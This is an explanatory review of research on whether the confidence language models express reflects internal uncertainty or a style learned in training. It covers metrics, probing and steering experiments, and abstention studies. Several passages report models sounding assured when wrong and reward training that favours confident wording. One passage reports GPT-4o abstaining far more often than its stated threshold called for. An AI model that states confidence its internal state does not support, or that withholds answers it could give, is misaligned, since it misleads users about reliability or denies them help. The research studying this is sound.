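# Whether the Confidence Language Models Express in Long Outputs Reflects Internal Uncertainty or Learned Style

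## Stated confidence and the ways to measure internal uncertainty

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often produce answers that include expressions of confidence or doubt. Suppose a user asks about an obscure railway bridge. The model answers that the bridge is a stone arch, that it "probably" opened in 1874, and that its engineer was, "I think", Thomas Reed. A reader will trust the claim about the stone arch more than the engineer's name. Whether that is justified depends on why the model wrote "I think". Its internal state may have been less certain about the engineer, or it may have learned in training that answers about obscure bridges tend to contain such phrases.

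There are three views of what a model's stated confidence reflects. The readout view holds that a model assesses its own answer and that its words report this assessment. The style view holds that stated doubt is a learned writing style with little connection to the model's internal state. The separate-signal view holds that models contain useful information about their uncertainty, but that a different internal variable largely determines the confidence they express.

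Telling these views apart requires measuring both stated confidence and internal uncertainty. Stated confidence is any expression of confidence in a model's text, whether a number, a category or a hedge. Researchers estimate internal uncertainty from the model's probabilities, its activations (the numbers it computes while producing each token) or repeated samples of its answers, and never from its statements about itself.

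### The forms stated confidence takes

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I think". Its opposite is a strengthener, such as "I am sure that". Neither corresponds to a precise probability. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how people express doubt and reports that speakers and listeners take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge out of politeness, and do so more often with someone of higher status. So the human writing that models learn from contains many hedges that don't express doubt.

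A verbal category is a label from a fixed scale, such as "almost no chance" to "almost certain", which researchers later convert into a number. With a numeric score, the model writes the number itself, such as "70%", usually because someone asked for it. Scores are easy to collect and grade, and they are the most common choice in research. Of the work that Ulmer and colleagues surveyed, 61% used numbers, and only 19% considered hedges that occur naturally in the answer. This matters for long outputs because a finding about requested scores need not hold for the hedges a model writes in running prose without being asked.

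Abstention, or declining to answer, may be the strongest expression of doubt, but it leaves no claim to score, so studies tend to exclude it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, left abstentions out of their results. These made up about 1% of responses under an ordinary prompt and 10% when the prompt asked for hedges. If the excluded questions were the most doubtful ones, the remaining answers are a biased sample. In a long answer, a model can also abstain less visibly, by leaving out a doubtful claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) describes filtering low-confidence claims out of a response, and warns that the edited text sounds more confident even though some errors remain.

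To compare hedges with a model's internal uncertainty, researchers need to turn the hedges into numbers. Yona and colleagues measured decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to a claim being true based only on how the response words it. In practice, a second language model estimates this probability, and how well its scores match human ratings depends on the scoring setup. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge model's scores with human ratings of the same hedges. The correlation was 0.67 with the paper's own scoring prompt and 0.21 with the 2024 setup. On 800 texts of various lengths, the paper's prompt reached 0.68. That is decent agreement, but it still leaves considerable noise in decisiveness scores.

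A model's writing style owes much to a late stage of its training. After the model has learned to continue text and imitate sample answers, developers collect preference data by showing human raters, or another model, pairs of responses to the same request and recording which one the rater prefers. A reward model learns to predict these choices by scoring each response, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.) No step compares the model's words with its own probabilities. If raters tend to prefer assured answers to hedged ones, the reward model learns to score assurance highly, and the language model learns to sound assured whether or not it is right. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay that offers more argument than measurement, makes this case at length. Work on reward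 models supports the general mechanism. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases towards surface features to the reward models' training data and concludes that standard training magnifies them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models respond to the writing style of particular model families, which can steer training towards familiar phrasing at the expense of quality.

### Four ways to estimate internal uncertainty

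Measures of internal uncertainty differ in which stage of producing an answer they examine. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages. A model turns its input into hidden states, which are long lists of numbers, and converts a hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Sampling repeatedly from those probabilities produces whole answers, and those answers have meanings. Each step loses some of the information in the step before it.

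Token-level entropy takes its reading at the probabilities. For a given position in the text it is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next and p(v) is the probability of that token given the prompt and the text so far. If one token holds nearly all the probability, H is close to zero. The measure needs access to the next-token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold, but it costs nothing beyond the original answer. Its weakness is that it responds to wording as much as to substance. "10 cents" and "$0.10" compete for probability although they are the same answer, and a model about to give an opinion can have a dozen ways to begin the sentence and only one opinion. Averaging over a sentence creates a further problem, because a single doubtful position (the engineer's surname, say) disappears among twenty routine ones. Some methods therefore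 pool the probabilities claim by claim.

Sampling consistency works from text alone. The researcher asks the same question again, k times, and counts how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

C = 1 − (contradicting answers) / k.

Yona and colleagues used k = 20. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require generating twenty more answers and using a judge to compare them. Their version assumed short answers with one claim each. In a long answer, many samples will not mention the claim at all, so Liu and colleagues add 0 to the inconsistency total for a sample that supports the claim, 1 for a sample that contradicts it, and 0.5 for a sample that doesn't mention it. Suppose 12 of 20 samples support the 1874 opening, 3 contradict it and 5 never give a date. The rule for short answers yields 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, and the rule for long answers yields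 1 − 5.5/20 = 0.725. If no other sample mentions the claim, the long-answer rule gives 0.5, so an optional claim can look doubtful even if the model would state it correctly every time someone asked for it.

C also misses repeated mistakes. If a model names the same wrong engineer in all twenty samples, C is 1. Liang and colleagues give the example of a mathematics question on which a small model's samples agreed on a wrong answer, although its hidden state lay near a direction that marks uncertainty.

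Semantic entropy combines sampling with entropy. The researcher samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. The usual test is whether each answer entails the other, according to a small model trained to judge entailment. The entropy then runs over groups instead of tokens:

SE = −Σ p(g) log p(g),

where p(g) is the total probability of the answers in group g or, for those who have only the text, the share of samples that fall into it. If seven of ten samples name Reed and three name someone else, the same person each time, SE is 0.61 (with natural logarithms). If all ten name Reed in ten different phrasings, SE is zero, which repairs the main defect of token-level entropy. The repeated mistake remains invisible, though, and with few samples the estimate tends to come out too low. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge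 in Large Language Models*, worked with five samples per question, which allows five groups at the most. The method also expects an answer short enough to have one meaning. Two biographies of 300 words will almost never entail each other, so each would form its own group and the entropy would be high for every biography, good or bad.

A probe goes straight to the hidden states. It is a small classifier or regression, in the simplest case

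c = σ(w·h + b),

where h is the hidden state, w and b are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training it takes full access to the activations and a stock of labels. After that, one pass through the model is enough. The labels settle what the probe measures. Most researchers label each answer as right or wrong, which makes the output an estimate of correctness, while others train the probe to predict semantic entropy without the sampling. Such probes may not travel well: Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, point to several studies in which probes for truthfulness generalised poorly. There is also a gap between finding information and showing that the model uses it. A probe can recover uncertainty that plays no part in the choice of the words "I think". To test for use, researchers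 have to intervene, for instance by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and watching how the output changes.

These four procedures can give different results for the same claim, so any mention of "the model's internal uncertainty" must include the procedure used to measure it.

### Calibration against the facts and against the model

Factual calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. Of all the claims that carry a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be true. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the bin's size:

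ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Zero is perfect. It is possible to be perfect and useless, however. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, and its confidence gives no help in finding the errors.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores. Liang and colleagues used it to see how much each stage of the computation reveals about correctness, testing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on short trivia questions. A classifier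 that had only the meanings of sampled answers scored 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.884, and adding hidden states as well raised it to 0.908, so the earlier stages hold slightly more information about correctness. Even a respectable AUROC is not enough for every use. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues with excellent calibration and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

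Both of these metrics need an answer key. Faithful calibration does not, because it compares the model's words with the model itself: it is agreement between decisiveness and internal uncertainty, whether or not the claim is true. For one claim with decisiveness D and internal confidence C, the score is

F = 1 − |D − C|,

and a response gets the average over its claims. Yona and colleagues introduced the measure, with C from sampling consistency. A model that flatly names the wrong engineer, and does so in all twenty samples, scores F = 1. It is faithful and wrong. The debate over readout and style turns mainly on this kind of agreement, since a report can be accurate about a mistaken belief.

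Averaging F over a whole set of questions runs into trouble. If a model never hedges, D is always 1 and F is simply C, so a model with high internal confidence looks faithful without adjusting a single word. The remedy in the 2024 paper is conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. It takes the average F at each level of internal confidence and then averages those levels evenly:

cMFG = average over v from 0 to 1 of E[F | C = v].

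In practice, researchers use ten bins. A model that is always fully decisive now scores 0.5, because C averages 0.5 when its values are evenly spread. Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for decisiveness unrelated to confidence, and *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms.

The formula gives 0.5 for a model that is always decisive, or that chooses at random between full assurance and none, but not for every model whose hedges ignore its internal state. If every claim gets the same middling hedge, D = 0.5, the average gap to C is 0.25 and cMFG is 0.75. If D is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, cMFG is about 0.67. Actual models mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7, below the 0.75 that a constant middling hedge would get. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that hedges follow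 internal confidence, unless something else rules out blanket hedging.

Two papers from June 2026 found other faults in how cMFG handles its bins. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) points out that empty bins receive a default value of 0.5. A model whose internal confidence never drops below 0.6, and whose words match it perfectly, would have six empty bins out of ten and score 0.7 instead of 1. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), on reasoning traces, uses the same repair, a variant called cMFG\* that weights each bin by its width on the confidence scale. This evens out coverage of the scale but does not change F, so the reward for uniformly noncommittal wording remains.

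### Three claims about a bridge

The same weakness appears inside a single answer. Let the internal confidence for the three claims about the bridge be C = 0.95 for the stone arch, 0.70 for the opening date and 0.45 for the engineer. (The numbers are as fictional as the bridge.)

Suppose the model hedges all three claims equally, with D = 0.70. The gaps are 0.25, 0 and 0.25, and the mean F is 0.83. Now suppose it hedges each claim according to its confidence but hedges too much, with D = 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25. Every gap is 0.20, and the mean F is 0.80. The second answer scores lower even though its hedging shows the reader which claim to check first.

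| How the answer hedges | D for arch, date, engineer | Mean F | Order of the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same everywhere | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.83 | Not shown |
| By confidence, but too timidly | 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.80 | Correct |
| Most on the surest claim | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.77 | Reversed |
| Not at all | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.70 | Not shown |

The third row is perhaps the most worrying, because an answer that hedges the claims in exactly the wrong order scores only 0.03 worse than the one that hedges them in the right order.

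Average closeness and claim-by-claim tracking are therefore separate results, and a study needs to report both. F or a similar measure can be used for closeness, and the correlation between D and C across the claims of an answer can be used for tracking. That correlation is 1 in the second row and undefined in the first, because D never varies there. The correlation alone is not enough, since it doesn't show that every hedge in the second row is too strong.

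Real data show the same gap between averaged and per-question results. Zhang and colleagues asked 30 models for confidence scores from 0 to 10 on short classification questions and compared the scores with the probability of the chosen option. The two correlated at 0.48 when averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, but the correlation across individual questions was only 0.135 on average. The averages therefore make the scores appear to follow the probabilities more closely than they do on individual questions.

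### Why long outputs are harder

Researchers developed most of these tools on short answers. The 2024 experiments of Yona and colleagues used factual questions with one claim per answer, and Liu and colleagues capped answers at 250 tokens. A page of prose might contain forty claims, and a single score for the page hides how internal confidence varies among them. Even cMFG conditions on the confidence of the whole response, so it puts a high-confidence claim and a low-confidence one from the same answer in the same bin.

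The model's confidence in a claim also depends on the text before it. Suppose the answer about the bridge goes on to say that the structure was 150 years old in 2024. Once the model has written "1874", the age is simple arithmetic, so token-level entropy will be close to zero. But if only seven in ten fresh samples give the year as 1874, only seven in ten will support the age. The first figure reflects the model's confidence given what it has already written, and the second reflects its confidence without that text. Both are correct, and it isn't obvious which one a hedge should match. A human writer who had said "probably 1874" would be unlikely to repeat "probably" before the age, yet a judge who scores the sentence about the age alone will mark it as fully decisive.

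Studies also differ in the unit they score. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* scores sentences, Liu and colleagues score claims, and *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* scores the steps of a reasoning trace before combining them. A sentence may contain two claims hedged by a single "probably". Claims are finer units, but a language model usually has to extract them, and it does so imperfectly. *IUQ* (2026), which presents a method for long answers, gives the example of a single extracted claim that contains both a birth year and a birthplace. Two samples of a long answer also don't contain the same claims in the same order, so they can't be compared item by item. The practical compromise is to take the claims from one response and check each against the full text of the others. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty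 Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* recommends this as the default and finds that about five samples are typically enough.

*IUQ* instead turns each claim into questions that the model answers outside the original text. This gives every claim a fixed unit and removes the influence of the sentences before it. But the resulting number measures the model's confidence when it answers a short question about the engineer, which may differ from its confidence when it wrote "I think" halfway through a paragraph.

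## The view that stated confidence reads out an internal self-assessment

If the readout view is right, researchers should be able to find a model's assessment of its answer in its activations, and altering that assessment should alter the stated confidence. A group at Google DeepMind showed both in 2026. Their experiments are the best evidence for this view, but nearly all of them concern confidence ratings that the model was asked to give for short answers.

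### Asking a model whether its answer is true

The idea that models can assess their own answers predates the evidence from activations. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text. After a model answered a question, they showed it the question and the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true", called P(True). With twenty worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than answers in general. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 0.5. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short questions, but less on computer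 programs and worked solutions to mathematics problems, which were the longest outputs in the study.

A second measure, P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", needs no proposed answer. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, through an added output, to predict the share that would be correct. On new trivia questions, its predictions separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.86. The same training carried over well to arithmetic (0.93) but poorly to writing Python functions (0.69) and completing stories (0.61).

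Neither P(True) nor P(IK) appears in the model's text. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training models to write a percentage, but early experiments brought no major gains and they continued with the added output. The 2022 results therefore show that models contain information from which a self-assessment could be made, but not whether their words report one. In footnotes, the researchers raise two further doubts. A model has no explicit way of distinguishing text it wrote from text someone gave it, so P(True) may assess an answer without assessing it as the model's own. P(IK) may also reflect how hard a question is for anyone. As a partial check on this second doubt, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

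### First-order and second-order confidence

A self-assessment could arise in two ways. In a first-order account, confidence is the strength of the signal that determined the answer. For a language model, that signal is the probability of the answer's tokens. If "Reed" had a probability of 0.9 when the model wrote it, the model reports high confidence. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a separate evaluation of how well the finished answer fits the question. Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw set out this distinction for human decisions in 2017. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind paper that Daw co-authored, compares the two processes to recall and recognition. Someone may recall a name and then recognise that it is wrong.

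Either account would support the readout view, since in both the stated confidence reflects an internal state. On the second-order account, a separate evaluation could also catch mistakes that the original signal missed. Kumaran and colleagues go further and argue that a first-order system cannot detect its own errors at all, because its signal always peaks at the answer it chose. That seems too strong, because a model's first choice may have a probability of only 0.3, and a model that reported this number would rightly call the answer doubtful. However, a first-order system can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when both had the same probability.

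### Tracing a rating through Gemma

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked when a model computes its confidence rating. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the model computes the rating from the question and answer only when asked for it. Under the cached-retrieval hypothesis, the model evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

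The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions with answers a few tokens long. The prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and a final colon, after which the model wrote its choice without reasoning first. Each token has a hidden state, which Gemma's 62 layers update in turn, and attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The hidden state at the line break can therefore draw on the question and the answer, but not on the instructions that follow. If it already holds a confidence signal, that would be evidence against the just-in-time hypothesis.

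The researchers first tested steering. They averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest rating and 25 with the lowest, and used the difference between the two averages as a vector. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised the model's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the same procedure worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, whose state produces the answer's first token. The signal seems to appear at the line break before it appears at the colon, and the position most closely tied to choosing the answer plays no detectable part.

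Patching tests whether a position holds enough information to restore a lost rating. The researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and ratings of previously confident answers fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered almost all of it, as expected, because the colon's state turns directly into the model's output. In a companion experiment, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the state at the line break with an average, which partly disrupted the ratings.

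The line break might still hold a copy of the answer instead of an assessment of it. To distinguish these possibilities, Kumaran and colleagues swapped the model's line-break states between questions. When an answer rated with high confidence received the state from one rated with low confidence, its rating fell, and the opposite swap raised it, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. These shifts exceeded the disruption caused by control swaps between answers with similar ratings. The results are hard to reconcile with a model that picks its ratings at random or by rote. An internal variable sets the ratings, and it can be transferred from one question to another.

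Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions to trace how information reaches the colon, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than stopping it from attending to an irrelevant token. Stopping it from attending to the line break changed about 21%, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Stopping the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect peaked earlier, in layers 22 to 28. Information flows from the answer tokens to the line break and then to the colon.

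The results are less clear for the longer prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon. Blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the signal reaches the colon through the instructions. Ratings changed in 70% of cases when no later token could attend to the answer, and in 40% when only the line break could. Some of the evaluation must therefore happen at other tokens, possibly after the request for a rating has begun. The paper calls cached retrieval the dominant pathway but not the only one, which is a fair reading, although "dominant" fits the short prompt better than the long one.

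It is also unclear how automatic the evaluation is. The experimental prompt opens by stating an answer that the model gave earlier, which may invite a judgement. The prompt that first produced the answers began with the rating instructions. Neither setup had the model answer a question for someone who had shown no interest in its confidence.

### What the stored signal contains

Token probabilities explain little of the rating. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens in six ways, including their mean, minimum and variance. Together these explained about 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. For comparison, Gemma's rating of the same answer under the earlier prompt explained 40%, so the ratings were only moderately stable.

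This is strong evidence against the simplest first-order account, in which the rating restates the probability of the answer's tokens, but weaker evidence for a second-order account. A hidden state in Gemma consists of 5,376 numbers, which can encode the topic, the kind of answer, the familiarity of a name and much else. The hidden state predicts the rating better than six summaries of token probability do, but this does not show which of these things the rating follows. The rating could also reflect how firmly the model is committed to its answer rather than how good the answer is.

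The richer signal also does not produce a more accurate rating. Gemma's ratings separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.71, while the mean log-probability alone reached 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that a second-order signal can have its own bias. People and language models both tend to become more confident in an option once they have chosen it. A rating that faithfully reports such a signal can therefore still mislead. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) compared prompts that contained a model's confidently wrong answer with otherwise identical prompts that contained the true one. It identified internal circuits that inflate the stated score, and these were largely the same across datasets.

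In small models, stated confidence may hardly vary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This doesn't necessarily mean that the mechanism is missing. Kumaran and colleagues found a confidence signal in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral, even though it put about 92% of its ratings in the top category.

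Magistral is also the closest their work comes to long outputs. The model wrote a reasoning trace and a short answer, up to 1,024 tokens in all, and then rated the answer. Patching the line break after the answer restored much of the lost confidence, as in Gemma. Swaps also moved the rating, mainly when a doubtful answer received a confident state, though there were few doubtful answers to test because so many ratings were at the top of the scale. But replacing the line break's state with an average had no effect here. Probes predicted the eventual rating increasingly well along the trace, and did about as well at its last token as at the line break. The signal was spread over many tokens, so it could apparently still reach the colon from other tokens when the line break's state was replaced. However, the rating still applied to one short answer, and the experiment didn't examine any doubts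 that Magistral expressed in the trace.

### Whether models act on their confidence

If the signal is a real self-assessment, it should affect more than a rating. For example, a model should be more likely to withhold an answer when its confidence is low. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the models had to answer each question with a single number.

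In the first of four phases, the models had to choose an option. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions, and asked each model in a separate pass to rate its answer in one of ten categories. The second phase offered abstention as a fifth option and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when the option probability from the first phase was about 77%. That probability predicted abstention far better than the difficulty of the question, the ease of finding relevant material on Wikipedia, or the wording did. It was still not a very good predictor, since a regression on it alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 would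 be a perfect fit.

In the third phase, the researchers steered the activations of Gemma, the only one of the four models they steered. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among possible routes, attributed 67% of the change to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real options and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

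The swing is impressive, but the way the researchers built the steering vector makes it harder to interpret. They contrasted questions on which Gemma's best option had a large lead over abstention with questions on which the lead was small, so the vector is bound to contain some preference for answering over abstaining. The mediation analysis has a similar problem, since its measure of shifting confidence includes the abstention option's probability, which largely determines whether the model abstains. The intervention shows that this direction controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in the answer.

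In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o's abstentions depended about equally on this threshold and on its option probability from the first phase. But GPT-4o was far too cautious. At 80% confidence, it should have answered under any threshold below 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

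The result most relevant to the readout view is that, in all four models, the requested rating and the option probability each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other. The two correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. So a rating shares some internal cause with a separate decision and is more than a phrase the model produces on request. But although the rating helped predict abstention, it was barely better than guessing at predicting whether an answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60 across the models, against 0.63 to 0.75 for the option probability.

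### Detecting errors after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues' study of error detection returns to trivia questions and to the line break after the answer. Gemma answered 7,227 questions, 75.5% of them correctly, and rated each answer. It then saw each answer again, judged it correct or incorrect with a single letter, and gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it can detect some of its errors but misses about two-thirds of them.

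The accept-or-reject verdicts agreed much better with the ratings than with token probabilities. Log-probability alone predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding the rating raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which ones Gemma would reject (0.48), while the rating reached 0.74. This is hard to explain with a first-order account, because something other than the strength of the original signal separates the errors Gemma catches from the ones it misses.

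A sceptic could reply that the rating and the verdict answer two versions of the same question, so their agreement shows consistency more than insight. The accuracy figures support that reply, since the rating predicted whether the first answer was correct about as well as the log-probability did (0.74 and 0.76). The second answers are better evidence for the readout view. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had accepted, and overall accuracy rose to 79.2%. About a third of the changes to wrong answers corrected them. Neither the ratings nor any other outward measure predicted which changes would succeed (their combined AUROC was 0.48), whereas a probe at the line break reached 0.61. That figure is modest and comes from 856 cases, but a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. This suggests that the internal state contains some information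 that the stated rating leaves out.

The causal results resemble those for ratings. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the line break's state recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing only the line break's contribution changed nothing, but removing the last answer token's contribution seriously impaired the ability, and removing both impaired it further in some middle layers. The line break can therefore carry much of the evaluation but isn't necessary for it, because the last answer token holds an overlapping copy.

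The researchers also showed Gemma wrong answers from another model, labelled as a candidate's. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones and 2% of the absurd ones, compared with 59% of its own errors on the same questions. So the evaluation measures how well an answer fits the question, whoever wrote it, but passes more of the kind of mistake that Gemma itself makes. This supports the doubt that Kadavath and colleagues raised in 2022. Such an assessment can be useful without meeting the stricter definitions of introspection, which require a model to draw on information about itself that can't be learned from the text alone.

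### What it would take to explain a spontaneous hedge

There is good evidence that models of several kinds report an internal variable when asked to rate their confidence in short answers. The experiments don't show whether hedges in long answers also reflect such a variable, largely because of how they were designed. In the tracing study, Kumaran and colleagues had a second model confirm that none of Gemma's answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably". This ensured that their steering vectors captured confidence and not hedged wording, but it also left them with no hedges to study.

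One obstacle for this view is that a hedge can come before the claim it qualifies, as in "the bridge probably opened in 1874". The signal traced in Gemma forms after the answer, and steering the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. For "probably" to reflect a self-assessment, the model would need an earlier signal, perhaps a forecast like P(IK) of whether it is about to get the date right. In the abstention study, Gemma's activations just before it answered explained up to 39% of the variance in its ratings, which hints at such a signal. But those questions were multiple-choice, so Gemma had already read the correct answer among the options. In running prose, the date doesn't exist until the model writes it. A hedge that follows its claim, as in "the engineer was Thomas Reed, I think", would be easier to explain.

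The signal would also have to attach to individual claims. A prompt that asks for a rating contains one answer and marks its end with a line break. A paragraph about the bridge contains a dozen claims, some of them in the same sentence. The model would have to assess each one and keep the results separate, so that doubt about the engineer didn't affect its confidence about the stone arch. In Magistral, information about the rating built up over the whole reasoning trace, which suits an assessment of the final answer. It is unknown whether a model can also retrieve a separate assessment of a single claim within a long output.

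Even a timely, claim-specific signal would have to influence the model's choice of words. A request for a rating forces the model to express its confidence on a scale, but in ordinary prose a hedge such as "probably" is optional, and its use also depends on habits of genre, politeness and whatever tone training has rewarded. The swap experiment could be adapted to test this directly by exchanging the internal states for a doubtful and a well-known claim in a long answer, then checking whether the hedging changes there but not on neighbouring claims. A simpler experiment, which Kumaran and colleagues list among the things they did not try, would tell a model to respond "uncertainly" or "confidently" and check where the instruction takes effect. If the instruction altered the stored evaluation, tone and self-assessment would be closely linked. If it altered only the final step, a model could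 sound doubtful about an answer it had rated highly internally.

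## The view that stated doubt is a learned style

On the style view, phrases such as "I think" come mostly from habits of genre, politeness and tone. *The Polite Liar* makes a philosophical case for this view, using Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. It argues that preference training produces such speech by design, because raters reward an impression of reliability and the reward does not depend on the evidence. Studies of models before and after preference training can test this claim.

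### Hedging before preference training

Raters have not yet shaped the tone of a model trained only to continue text. If hedging is imitation, such a model should hedge where its training text does, regardless of what it knows. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. They used no instruction tuning or preference training.

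Their internal signal was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token)),

where the sum runs over the n tokens of the text. The researchers wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that gave real figures invented deeds, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the art of flying. The average perplexity was 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. On a small set of prompts that the researchers followed through training, the ratio between invented and real events grew from 1.21 to 1.50.

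Hedging on unfamiliar questions, by contrast, showed no upward trend during training. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "do not know" and "have not heard" in 30 to 50 continuations of each question, and the rate on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8%. The model did hedge, although the paper describes it as never learning to express uncertainty. It hedged more on familiar questions (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%), but this difference is only suggestive because it rests on seven snapshots of a single training run. In the training texts, officials often open a confident reply with "this foolish minister does not know", and the model seems to have copied this courtesy along with the familiar question formats. English GPT-2 models, trained on web text, hedged about 4% of the time on both kinds of question, and Japanese models trained partly on Wikipedia hardly hedged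 at all.

This is good evidence that a model can learn hedges as empty formulas, but weaker evidence that the model was uncertain and failed to express it. The perplexity figures measure the model's surprise at the researchers' prompts, not its doubt about the text it then wrote. When a prompt had the envoy Zhang Qian present the art of flying to the emperor, the model continued that the emperor was greatly pleased. That is a reasonable continuation of a story, and the model was trained only to continue text, not to correct premises. The largest model in the comparison also had only 1.56 billion parameters.

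The confidence scores that models give when asked also show signs of imitation. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that four models gave scores only in multiples of five, much as people round their estimates, and mostly between 80% and 100%. But telling a model that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" hardly changed the distribution of its scores.

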